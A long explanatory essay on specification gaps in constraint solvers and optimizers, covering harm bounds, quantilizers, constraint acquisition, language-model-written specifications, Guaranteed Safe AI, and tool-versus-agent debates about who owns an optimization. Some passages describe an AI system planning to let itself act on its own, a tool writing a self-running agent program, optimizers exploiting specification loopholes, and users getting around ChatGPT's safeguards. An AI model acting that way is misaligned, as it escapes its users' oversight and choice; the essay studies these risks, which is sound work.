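| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

In the last row, every satisfying solution could be a disaster. Each bit of remaining choice that the specification removes doubles the bound.

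The true risk may be far lower. On the ward, a third of rosters have Ana on Thursday with or without the constraints, but the formula gives a bound of 1.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In the burning building, every explosion meets the condition, so the risk with a plain condition is exactly what the formula gives. The disk is in between, since the agent both succeeds and does damage by deleting files. A random set of deletions destroys the thesis or the photos 75% of the time, compared with 92% for a random set that frees enough space. The user therefore needs to know whether what makes a solution work also tends to make it harmful.

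The bound also depends on the pick being random. In the worst case, the solver picks a disaster if even one of the million satisfying solutions is disastrous, though that is only one candidate in a billion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar result for a robot that a human can switch off. If the human knows only that the robot will improve its objective, the robot might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain. The best the human can do with certainty is avoid any loss by switching the robot off immediately.

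Real solvers follow default values and search orders, so their choices are neither random nor adversarial. If no satisfying solution comes up more than k times as often as in a uniform draw, the bound becomes kH/p. For the ward's two fixed parity conditions, k is 18/16, or 1.125, so the bound loosens only slightly, but k is 18 for a solver that always returns the same roster.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced researcher Jessica Taylor's design, which uses the same arithmetic to make optimization safer. A system that maximizes its stock market profits might cause a crash, because its objective doesn't mention crashes. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a set of actions that are mostly safe, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

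Suppose there are a million such trading plans, ten of which would crash the market. If q is 1%, the quantilizer picks from the best 10,000 plans, so the risk of a crash is at most 10 in 10,000, or one in a thousand. If one of the ten is the most profitable plan, a maximizer will always choose it.

A random pick among satisfying solutions is a quantilizer that scores every satisfying candidate 1 and every other 0, with q equal to p. A user can also set q higher. If one plan in a thousand satisfies the specification and q is 1%, the quantilizer succeeds one time in ten, but the bound on harm is ten times lower. The user can therefore limit the risk from a very demanding specification by accepting that the search will often fail.

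The method is only as safe as the actions it starts from. Human trading plans have a record that someone can check, but a random sequence of computer commands may well do damage. The bound also depends on average harm, so one plan in a trillion can still matter if it would be a trillion times worse than an ordinary mistake. If each use has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 independent uses is 63%.

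### Faster search through the same solutions

A faster solver doesn't change which solutions satisfy a specification. When any satisfying solution is acceptable, a solver that fills the ward's roster in a millisecond chooses from the same eighteen rosters as one that takes an hour, and neither has an objective that ranks them. A new version may return a different roster because its default values have changed, but this is as likely to help Ana as to hurt her.

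This reply holds for problems that both the weaker and the stronger solver can handle, but not for optimization. A weak optimizer may stop at the recommender's balanced state, while a strong one may continue to the extreme.

Stronger search can reduce the damage from a gap in the specification. In one case, apt-get removed the Linux kernel to install OCaml, but OPIUM found a solution that kept the kernel. OPIUM could compare more solutions, and its objective of removing few packages happened to protect something the user cared about.

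### Problems with no ordinary solution

Stronger search also solves problems that used to end in failure. These problems are more likely to lack an ordinary solution, and the bound is weakest when there isn't one. Installing Steam on Pop!_OS was one such problem. APT found a solution that removed the desktop, while the graphical software shop failed harmlessly.

Failure is sometimes a safeguard. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump breaks down if the user asks for something too unlikely, and a time limit on a solver can have a similar effect. A more powerful solver gets further before it reaches the limit, so the user loses some of that protection even if the specification stays the same.

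In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong gives an extreme case. Someone asks an AI system for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The system is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. A weaker planner might never find such a plan. The argument applies only if the request is for the best plan, or is so demanding that no ordinary plan will do, and if the model can include the system as a resource. The ward's model contains only nurses and nights, so no amount of search will produce a roster that puts the solver in charge.

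Better solvers also lead users to attempt larger tasks, in which a single gap has more chances to do harm. If the ward forgets to specify that Ana has Thursdays off and picks each week's roster at random, the chance that she has to work at least one Thursday is 33% for one week, 80% for four weeks and almost 100% for a year. A ward that plans one week at a time will probably hear from Ana after the first mistake and add the rule. A ward that plans the whole year at once may post a roster with about seventeen wrong Thursdays before anyone complains.

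## Can the missing requirements be found and added?

If a ward waits for Ana to complain, it learns about her Thursdays only after a scheduling mistake. Several methods are meant to uncover such rules earlier, but most work only if somebody thinks of the rule or at least recognizes a solution that breaks it.

### Stating preferences

The roster's constraints have mostly been hard, so every solution has to meet them. Users can also write soft constraints, which a solution may break. In weighted MaxSAT, the user gives each soft clause a weight, and the solver satisfies all the hard clauses while keeping the total weight of the broken soft ones as low as possible. MaxSMT, which Pinckney and colleagues used for NPM packages, extends this to formulas with arithmetic.

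Soft constraints help when a user's requirements can't all be met. If the ward insists that no nurse works more than once, no roster exists. If it instead makes this a soft constraint for each nurse, the solver breaks it for one of them and returns one of the usual eighteen rosters.

The weights need care, though. Suppose the ward remembers Ana's Thursdays off but enters them as a preference with a weight of 1, while Ben and Cal's wishes to have Thursday off get a weight of 2 each. Somebody has to work that night, and the solver picks Ana because overriding her preference adds the smallest penalty. A ranking has the same problem if Ana's wish comes last, because the solver satisfies higher-ranked wishes first. If Ana can't work Thursdays, the rule has to be a hard constraint.

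Weights and rankings don't help a ward that has forgotten the rule, and the preferences it does state can make the problem slightly worse. When the ward asked for Cal to work as few nights as possible, five of the twelve remaining rosters (42%) put Ana on Thursday, up from a third, because Ana and Ben had to cover more of the nights.

### Showing the user several answers

People often spot a problem in a concrete plan that they would never have listed in advance. In a 1979 article on public-sector planning, E. D. Brill argued that optimization models leave out issues that matter, so the best plan in the model may not be the best in reality. Brill and two colleagues later illustrated a method called modeling to generate alternatives with a problem in land use. It has four steps:

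1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Allow the cost to rise a little, say by 5%.
3. Within that limit, find a plan that differs as much as possible from those already found.
4. Repeat step 3, then show people the whole collection.

Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity, and a unit costs $50 from wind and $52 from solar. If we ignore the weather, the cheapest plan is all wind, for $5,000. With the 5% allowance, a plan can cost up to $5,250, and the one that differs most from all wind is all solar, for $5,200. The model doesn't include residents' dislike of turbines, but residents can now see that avoiding turbines would cost only 4% more.

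Energy planners use the method for this kind of omission. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) points out that it can find plans that serve goals nobody can state clearly as a formula. *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) applies it to a simplified model of US electricity and some road transport, and also uses it to uncover "knife-edge" solutions. In the paper's example, raising the price of wind from $50 to $53 would switch the cheapest plan from all wind to all solar.

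Comparing several plans also shows what they have in common. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) describes "must-haves", investments that appear in every near-optimal plan, and "must-avoids", which appear in none.

Nguyen and colleagues (2012) applied a similar idea to planners. When the user's preferences are unknown, their planners look for a set of plans that differ in their actions, in the states they pass through, or in how one action makes another possible. When the user is known to care about certain things, such as time and cost, but their relative importance is unknown, the planners look for a set that includes a good plan for most trade-offs. A traveller might get a fast flight, a cheap bus, and a train that falls between them in speed and price.

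The method works well on the roster. If the solver has to return three rosters that differ on every night, such as ABCA, BCAB and CABC, exactly one of them puts Ana on Thursday, because there are only three nurses. If the solver instead picked three different rosters at random, there would be a 73% chance that at least one put Ana on Thursday.

The manager still has to notice the missing requirement, which is harder in larger problems. If a ward has thirty nurses and one is on duty each night, showing every nurse on a Thursday takes thirty rosters. The solver also can't vary anything the model leaves out. If a planning model has no fact for scratches on the table, no set of plans will show them.

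### Learning rules from yes-or-no answers

Constraint acquisition programs build the specification from the user's reactions to examples. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) presents one called QuAcq. It starts with a list of candidate rules and shows the user an example that obeys all the rules learned so far but breaks at least one candidate. If the user accepts the example, QuAcq deletes every candidate that it breaks. If the user rejects it, QuAcq asks about parts of the example to find the rule responsible.

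On the ward, suppose QuAcq already has the stated constraints. It has fifteen candidates: twelve of the form "Ana can't work night 1", and three requiring different nurses on nights 1 and 3, nights 1 and 4, or nights 2 and 4. One round could go like this:

| Question to the manager | Answer | What QuAcq does |
|---|---|---|
| Is ABCA acceptable? | No | Looks for the rule that it breaks |
| Is Ana on night 1 and Ben on night 2 all right so far? | Yes | Deletes the two candidates against this |
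| And with Cal on night 3? | Yes | Deletes one more, and concludes that night 4 is involved |
| Is Ana on night 4 all right, with the other nights blank? | No | Concludes that night 4 is the whole problem |
| Ben on night 4? | Yes | Deletes the candidate against Ben |
| Cal on night 4? | Yes | Deletes the candidate against Cal and learns "Ana can't work night 4" |

The manager only had to recognize that ABCA wouldn't work, not come up with the rule. Four more rosters (BCAB, CABC, ABAC and ACBC) eliminate the remaining candidates, for a total of ten questions. A manager who explains the first "no" can avoid the next five questions.

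A "yes" to part of a roster means only that this part breaks no rule. It doesn't mean the rest can be filled in, since working that out could be as hard as solving the whole problem.

Bessiere and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows at most in proportion to m log n + b, where m is the number of rules to learn, n the number of variables and b the number of candidates. If the program could only ask about complete examples, it might need exponentially many. In their tests, averaged over ten runs, QuAcq needed this many questions:

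| Problem | Variables | Rules to learn | Candidates | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdey (a logic puzzle about shoppers) | 12 | 27 | 396 | 179 |
| Zebra (a larger logic puzzle) | 25 | 64 | 2,700 | 561 |
| Radio frequencies | 50 | 125 | 12,250 | 1,168 |
| Sudoku | 81 | 810 | 19,440 | 6,942 |

A person who took ten seconds to answer each question would need over nineteen hours for Sudoku. Bessiere and colleagues accept that some of these question counts look unrealistic for human users, but the user can also be a program, such as a robot simulator. QuAcq also needs far fewer questions when most of the rules are already known. It needed only 13 when given 90% of the radio rules in advance, which is encouraging for ward staff who have forgotten one rule out of many.

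QuAcq assumes that every rule it has to learn is on its list of candidates. Suppose the ward's list contains only the three rules about pairs of nights. When the manager rejects ABCA, that roster breaks only one candidate, "nights 1 and 4 have different nurses", so QuAcq adopts that rule without further queries. If the manager then accepts ABAC and ACBC, the process ends. The learned specification allows twelve rosters, and four of them still put Ana on Thursday.

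Standard tests can have this limitation too. *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) uses a nurse roster with 105 shifts and 32,760 candidate rules. Each candidate applies one of six relations to one of 5,460 pairs of shifts, so none can express that a nurse is unavailable on a particular day. The paper's main result is that predicting which candidates are likely to be real rules cut the number of questions by up to 72% across its tests.

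The user's answers also have to be right. If the manager forgets about Ana's Thursdays again and accepts ABCA, QuAcq permanently deletes the rule it should have learned. According to *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023), methods that ask questions couldn't yet handle wrong answers. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data and Positive and Negative Example Solutions* (2026) mentions newer work on unreliable data but says nobody has clearly defined a realistic use for it.

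### Learning rules from old rosters

A ward's past rosters may reflect the Thursday rule even if nobody has written it down. Suppose the last five were ABAC, BACB, CABC, ACAB and BABC. Every nurse appears on each of the first three nights, but Ana never appears on the fourth. A program that keeps every candidate rule these rosters satisfy will keep "Ana can't work night 4".

It will also keep "nights 2 and 4 have different nurses", which happens to be true of all five rosters. This is overfitting, where a program treats a coincidence as a rule. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that asks about examples that break a suspect rule. If the manager accepts ABCB, the rule about nights 2 and 4 is probably a coincidence. The program then tries smaller versions of the rejected rule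 in case part of it was right.

Balafas and colleagues tested this on five problems, starting with five correct solutions to each. For a nurse roster, the program without the extra stage used 189 questions and learned a specification that accepted only 33% of valid rosters. With the extra stage, it used 275 questions and learned a specification that accepted all the valid rosters in the researchers' sample.

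For a user who needs only one roster, the specification that accepted 33% might have been good enough, because in both versions every sampled roster that the learned specification allowed was valid. On the ward, too, the coincidental rule allows eight of the twelve acceptable rosters and no unacceptable ones.

Old rosters are often easier to get than a manager's time, and a ward may have many more than five. *Automating Personnel Rostering by Learning Constraints Using Tensors* (2018) reports that specifications learned from 50 example schedules accepted about 90% of valid schedules. But old rosters can be out of date. If Ana stopped working Thursdays just last month, a single earlier roster with her on a Thursday is enough to eliminate the rule that she doesn't work Thursdays.

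### Rules that have no effect

Sometimes a rule in the specification has no effect. Suppose the ward adds "Ana does not work on any night labelled Thurs", but the program labels that night "Thursday". The rule is vacuous, meaning that every roster satisfies it because it never applies.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that a design can pass model checking without meeting the requirement its engineers had in mind. A common example, which *LASA* (2025) uses in discussing computer chips, is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system satisfies this requirement if nobody ever sends a request.

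Part of a rule can also be redundant. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a requirement that, at some moment in the first ten seconds, either a vehicle's speed is above 100 or it exceeds 80 within the following ten seconds. Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the first condition makes no difference.

The ward can check a new rule by having the solver look for a roster that breaks it and obeys all the others. The solver can return ABCA for the correct Thursday rule but finds nothing for the mislabelled one, which means the mislabelled rule excludes no rosters that the other rules allow. The check would also flag "nobody works three nights", which is harmless because the rule against consecutive nights already guarantees it. Somebody therefore has to review each warning, and the check can't detect that a rule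 is missing.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checks as a standard step in commercial model checkers. It finds no equivalent for the commands and test suites that developers mostly use to check the work of AI agents.

### Specifications written by language models

A user can also describe the problem in ordinary words and have a language model write the specification. It is easy to find out whether the result runs, but much harder to find out whether it means what the user meant. In two benchmarks, the gap was:

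| What the language model wrote | Language model | Ran or looked valid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint models for 164 problems | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Planning problems | GPT-4o | 94.4% | 24.8% |

The first row comes from the best result Michailidis and colleagues reported. Only 2 of the 15 failures were visible errors, such as a crash. The other 13 programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer or wrongly found that no solution existed. The second row comes from *Planetarium* (2024), which tests translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Both models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones fail.

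Fixing visible errors can produce more hidden ones. Michailidis and colleagues had Kimi K2, an open-weight model, review its own work once. Visible errors fell from 37 to 16, but programs that ran and gave wrong results rose from 17 to 31, so only seven more problems ended up correct.

Some programs that pass with one set of data fail with another. For 23 of the problems, the researchers also tested the programs on sets of data hidden from the language models. In one test, GPT-5.1's programs solved 18 of the 23 with the data in the prompt, but only 14 with every set. The models sometimes wrote details of the example data into their programs, such as the size of a list, so a ward's program might work only until the ward hires a fourth nurse.

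Even the 91% may include incomplete specifications, because the benchmark grades only the solution a program returns. A program that leaves out the Thursday rule passes if it happens to return ABAC. Planetarium is stricter because it tests whether the generated planning problem is equivalent to the reference version. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025), which uses 13,203 of Planetarium's items, separately records whether each translation follows PDDL's rules, whether a planner can solve it, and whether it matches the reference.

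Newer benchmarks also require the language model to supply more of the specification. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces one in which the model has to work out the preconditions and effects of each action, and the resulting plan then runs in a simulated environment. Running the plan can expose a wrong precondition that a planner alone would accept. But one successful plan doesn't show that every plan the specification allows would be acceptable.

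There is less evidence for program specifications. The Dafny study found many specifications that were too weak, but it looked only at one small model's failures.

None of these scores measures what happens when the user's description leaves something out. *CP-SynC* (2026) has language models write checkers for the constraint models they produce, which can catch mistakes in translation. But if the description doesn't mention Ana's Thursdays, a checker based on it probably won't check for them. A majority vote among ten translations has the same weakness. On the ward, the vote might not even identify the correct translations, since ten correct translations could return ten different rosters.

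### The translator's choice

Whoever translates a vague description has to choose what it means. Suppose the manager writes that Ana can't work "at the end of the week". A language model could take this to mean Thursday, which leaves twelve rosters, or Wednesday and Thursday, which leaves six. If the manager meant both nights, half of the twelve rosters are unacceptable. The solver will satisfy whichever specification it is given, even if the translation was wrong.

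The user can treat the translator's choice as demonic, just like the solver's. If the words allow readings with satisfying solutions S₁, S₂ and so on, the user is safe whichever reading the translator picks when

S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ⊆ A

where ∪ combines the sets. In other words, every solution that any reading allows must be acceptable. When one reading is stricter than the others, as here, a cautious translator can choose it. All six of its rosters are acceptable whichever nights the manager meant. This fails if the strict reading leaves no solutions, or if the readings conflict, as they do when nobody knows whether to round distances or cut off the decimals.

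Unlike an ordinary solver, a language model can suggest rules from general knowledge. Its questions may well include whether any nurse has nights off or needs rest after a shift, and the first would bring out Ana's Thursdays. They are less likely to cover something peculiar to one ward. The user also has to check any rules the model adds without asking, since the user didn't choose them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

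Some researchers want to use formal specifications to make AI systems themselves safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't

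They mainly argue that testing can't rule out failures that nobody looked for. For example, they say OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Parts of the proposal address problems that solvers have. The safety specification has to be one that a system can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", so the system doesn't have to keep seeking a higher score. The world model can also include a range of possible behaviour for each person without predicting which will occur. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe across that whole range, which amounts to treating people's choices as demonic nondeterminism.

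A proof of safety is still only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, this bound is about 99% for ten steps but about 37% for a thousand.

Critics doubt that such models can be good enough. Andrew Dickson objects that any guarantee would apply only to a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his objection and replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer backup system if the two differ.

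The specification may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may track harm well in normal use but fail once an AI system optimizes for it. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asks how anybody would write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. The claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties is "risible", according to another comment on the post.

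Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do or optimize, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is fair, but people may trust a proof more than a test result, so a gap in the proof's specification could do more damage.

They also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates differ. This could work well on the ward, but only if someone or something proposes the version with the Thursday rule. The specifications with and without the rule differ on six rosters, and the manager only has to look at one of those rosters to know which specification is right.

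The most convincing reply is that many useful specifications are narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They also suggest using AI to translate programs between languages, where the old program supplies most of the specification for the new one. The other end of their scale is a specification that covers everything people might want in every context. Their proposed household robot, which must ensure "no harm comes to humans", is much closer to that end.

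By late 2026, the verifier appears to have advanced most. Dalrymple and colleagues had expected AI systems to take over much of the proof writing. The mathematician Levent Alpöge has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and ten AI agents wrote and verified a compression library. Progress on specifications is harder to see. People can still miss a condition in a one-line theorem, and in September *Bounded Loops* found that the checks on AI agents were mostly hand-written commands and tests. A guarantee for a general-purpose AI system would need a far more complete specification than any of these.

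## Does the optimization belong to the user?

People who call a result their own may mean that they chose it, that they endorse it, or that they are answerable for it, so others can expect them to explain and correct it. One of these can be true without the others. If the ward posts ABAC, the manager may endorse the roster and will have to answer to the nurses for it, but did not choose it over the other seventeen.

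*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) draws similar distinctions for work that people do with AI. In one example, a reviewer of scientific papers submits an objection that a language model wrote. Ye accepts this if the reviewer has assessed the objection and can defend it. Otherwise the reviewer is formally responsible for a judgment that nobody really owns. A record of where the objection came from wouldn't show which of these was the case. Similarly, a solver's log can show how the search reached ABAC, but not whether the manager endorses it.

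Feeling that a result is yours is different from endorsing it. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) cites studies in which people felt more ownership of AI-written text when they had more influence over it or wrote longer prompts. A manager who writes a long list of constraints may feel the same about a roster. But the ward's constraints didn't protect Ana's Thursdays, so this feeling is a poor guide to whether the manager would endorse the result.

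### Blame under a contract

The refinement calculus offers a precise way to work out who is answerable. Besides choices, Back and von Wright assign two kinds of condition to particular agents:

- An assertion is a condition that an agent has to meet. If it is false when the agent reaches it, the agent has breached the contract.
- An assumption is a condition that an agent relies on. If it is false, the agent has no further obligations and counts as having satisfied the contract, because the fault lies elsewhere.

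Back and colleagues explain that a breach by one side releases the other. In the square-root example, a user who enters −4 breaches the contract, so the computer has no further obligation.

Back and von Wright don't apply these rules to the ward, so what follows is a reconstruction. Suppose the contract requires the computer to return a roster that meets the stated constraints, and it returns CBCA, which has Ana on Thursday. Neither side has breached the contract. The manager had no winning strategy for keeping Ana's Thursdays free, because the contract left that choice to the computer. Someone is at fault only if they breached an earlier agreement, as the person who wrote the model did if they had agreed to ask about days off and didn't, or as the manager did if they had agreed to list them and didn't.

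The calculus also has a loophole. An agent can win by reaching its goal or by forcing the other side into a breach, but also by choosing an alternative in which one of its own assumptions is false. One of Back and von Wright's sample contracts allows this:

x := 1 ; (x := x + y ; [x > 1] ⊔ x := x + z) ; y := x − 1

The sign ⊔ marks a choice by the agent, and the square brackets here mark an assumption. Suppose y is 0. If the agent takes the left-hand alternative, x stays at 1, so the assumption that x is greater than 1 fails. The agent then counts as having satisfied the contract, whatever the goal was, even though its own choice made the assumption false. Most people wouldn't excuse someone who promised to patrol two rooms "if the door opens" and then held the door shut.

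### Tools and agents

People arguing about AI seldom call this "ownership". The nearest debate began in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting what he called tool AI. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces his argument. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter. The tool then shows the user the action, its likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out.

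Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could work this way too, and that it would be much safer than an agent. The argument is about safety, but it also bears on ownership, since a user who sees a plan before anyone carries it out can reject it. The forum post *Tools versus agents* gives an example where this matters, in which an AI system asked to "prevent human suffering" produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases.

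Yudkowsky objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the goal alone doesn't determine the answer. Google Maps can't check every route. Some fast search methods guarantee only that the route is within a known factor of the best one, so if the shortest route is 20 km and the factor is 1.5, the user may get a route of up to 30 km. The details of the algorithm determine which route the user gets.

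He also doubted that users could check the answers. Someone who asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move would have to read a tree of billions of possible continuations. Much software, such as a car's stability control, never asks for approval because asking would be more trouble than it was worth.

Yudkowsky tried to describe precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI system's suggestion, but didn't get far. The sets S and A give part of an answer, though this is again a reconstruction. Approval lets the user reject a solution that satisfies the constraints but isn't acceptable, if the problem is visible and the user recognizes it.

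Approval protects users much less against effects they don't think of. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth imagines a user asking a language model for a simple fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, and the user puts the plans online, but the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have said so if asked, but the user didn't think to ask. The user approved the design and decided to publish it, but presumably wouldn't have endorsed either choice with full information.

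A tool can also give the user a program that acts as an agent. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the forum writer Veedrac describes a language model that has no goals of its own. Asked for a better way to get a lot of paperclips, it writes a short program that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The user reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac argues that the danger comes from optimization, whether or not the system wants anything. Ownership is awkward here because the user would decide to run the program, but the program would then carry out plans the user had never seen.

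Karnofsky expected tools to be the default form of advanced AI. Gwern Branwen argued against this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarizes the objection as a claim that AI systems limited to computation will be less intelligent and efficient. Events in 2026 mostly support Gwern's view, since groups of agents found the September Navier–Stokes proof and wrote the lean-zip library. But the agents delivered their results a good deal like tools would, because people received a proof and a program that they could check before relying on them.

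### "The user owns all of it"

If the specification is sufficient, the user has ruled out everything they would object to, and the solver only chooses among solutions they would endorse equally. The solver has no aim of its own that could compete with the user's, so there is nobody else for the optimization to belong to. This argument is a reconstruction, as no published work appears to make it about solvers. A comment titled *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* comes close by suggesting that a tool is something whose goal somebody else has set. It then raises the question of how such a tool differs, at the level of the machine, from an agent programmed with the same goal.

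However, whether a specification is sufficient depends on facts the user may not know. Suppose Ben arranges on Sunday to be away on Tuesday night and tells nobody. On Monday, the manager enters every rule, including Ana's Thursdays, and runs the solver. The manager has been careful, but the specification is incomplete, so by this argument the roster is not the manager's own.

That would be a strange result if owning meant being answerable, because people usually judge a manager by what the manager knew or should have known. It is much less strange if owning means endorsing, because whether the manager would endorse a roster with full information depends on where Ben will be. So the argument is persuasive about endorsement, but it doesn't show that the user selected anything. Even with the Thursday rule, the solver's defaults select the roster from those that remain. A defender can reply that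 this last step expresses no preference, which is right when the user is truly indifferent, but not in the hard choices that Chang describes.

### "The search is a contribution of its own"

Setting a criterion and finding something that meets it are different contributions. When a Sudoku's clues allow only one grid, the solver has no choice of answer, but the person who typed in the clues may not know any of the missing numbers. Ronald Graham posed the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, and people credit Heule, Kullmann and Marek with solving it.

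Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky contains another example, though he used it to argue that planning is hard, not to settle who deserves credit. "Solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves" is a one-line specification, but it took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position within 20.

Cao (2026) takes a stricter view of creative work in *What Makes Creation Human?*, arguing that neither having the initial idea nor making the final selection is enough for authorship. The person's reasons must also shape the work as it develops, and they must be able to reject the system's default direction. On this test, someone who writes a specification once and accepts the first answer looks less like an author than someone who sees three rosters, realizes what is wrong with them and changes the constraints. Cao doesn't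 claim that meeting the test is sufficient for authorship.

A pupil who runs a Sudoku solver has the right answer but hasn't solved the puzzle. One objection is that a calculator does work too, and nobody credits it with part of a tax return. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) reports a similar comparison by Burk, who likens generative AI to a word processor and points out that we don't credit brushes or pencils with authorship. But the claim here is only that the pupil didn't find the solution, which is true even if the solver deserves no credit for finding it.

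*Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) describes a copyright proposal to treat the user as the creator if the output is predictable and under the user's complete control. This test doesn't settle whether the optimization belongs to the user, because "predictable" is ambiguous. In a Sudoku, for example, the clues determine every number in the grid, but people usually run a solver because they can't predict those numbers themselves.

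### "Modellers and programmers own a share"

In the ward example, changing one default from true to false changed the solver's answer from ABAC to CBCA. The person who set that default may not have written the constraint model. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* raises the same issue for generated works, where the people who train, own and use a model may each add creative judgment. It describes how to treat this layered authorship as a gap in the literature.

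Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Ye cites a study by Kim and colleagues suggesting that AI may have little influence on the general direction of a joint task but more on small decisions that users don't always notice. A solver's defaults are decisions of this kind. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) also cites findings by Noh that ordinary people spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems.

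The obvious worry is that responsibility becomes diluted. Whoever made CaDiCaL try the value true first had presumably never heard of Ana. If that person shares responsibility for every result the solver returns, a share means very little, and everyone involved can blame somebody else.

A reasonable repair, which is also a reconstruction, is to count only decisions whose effects the person knew about or could easily have found out. CaDiCaL's programmer then has no share in the optimization. A modeller who adds the alphabetical rule to speed up the search still has one, because reading the three remaining rosters is enough to see that Cal never works twice. So does a kidney exchange programme that keeps using the first plan its solver returns, knowing what Farnadi and colleagues found about the worst-off patients. The size of a person's share depends on what they could foresee, not on how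 much of the code they wrote.

### "The user accepted the risk"

A user may be responsible for a result without having chosen or endorsed it. Anyone who asks for any satisfying solution has agreed to accept whichever one the solver returns. Companies that sell AI coding tools have similar terms. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), GitHub's terms for its assistant Copilot make users fully responsible for its suggestions, including whether they break the law or infringe other people's rights. Sourcegraph's terms give users ownership of the outputs, and Replit warns that its code may be wrong and accepts no liability for it.

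A company can't make someone answerable just by writing that they are. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) explains that the usual practice of holding users liable assumes they can foresee the harm and intervene. Both assumptions may fail with more autonomous systems. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users can't be responsible for an AI agent's actions because they can't predict them, even if they wrote the prompt. If the manufacturer isn't responsible either, nobody is. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

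Solvers are a more favourable case than AI agents. The user needs to predict only what the specification permits, not which solution the solver will return, and the specification is written down. A manager could ask the solver for a roster with Ana on Thursday and see that one exists. This reply covers only effects that the model includes, so it doesn't address the scratched table. Another reply drops the link between control and responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions Goetze's proposal of vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for what another has done.

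People have little reason to accept a risk if it can bring them only blame. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who use AI help can be blamed for bad results but don't earn as much praise for good ones. Ye mentions a related problem that Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone, where responsibility falls on the nearest human even if that person had little control. Asking a user for confirmation can easily create this problem.

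### The same cases under each answer

| Case | User owns all of it | Search is a contribution | Others own a share | User accepted the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with one solution | Yes, if the clues are right | The solver found the grid | The setter fixed the answer | Only the risk of a misprint |
| Roster with the Thursday rule | Yes | The solver found one of twelve | Defaults settled which one | Yes, but little can go wrong |
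| Roster without it | No | The search order settled Ana's Thursday | So does anyone who should have asked about days off | Yes, since the manager knew the rule |
| Pop!_OS user | No | APT found a plan he hadn't imagined | So do System76 and APT's developers | Partly |
| Controller that traps the obstacle | No | The search found the loophole | So do the tool's developers | Only if the user knew of the danger |

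When someone copies a Sudoku's clues from a newspaper, the puzzle's setter, not the copier, has selected the solution. The copier can still endorse the answer, and would have to explain any mistake in typing the clues.

If the roster specification omits the Thursday rule, the solver may return ABAC by luck, and the manager would endorse that roster with full information. The manager is still answerable for having run the risk, like a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody.

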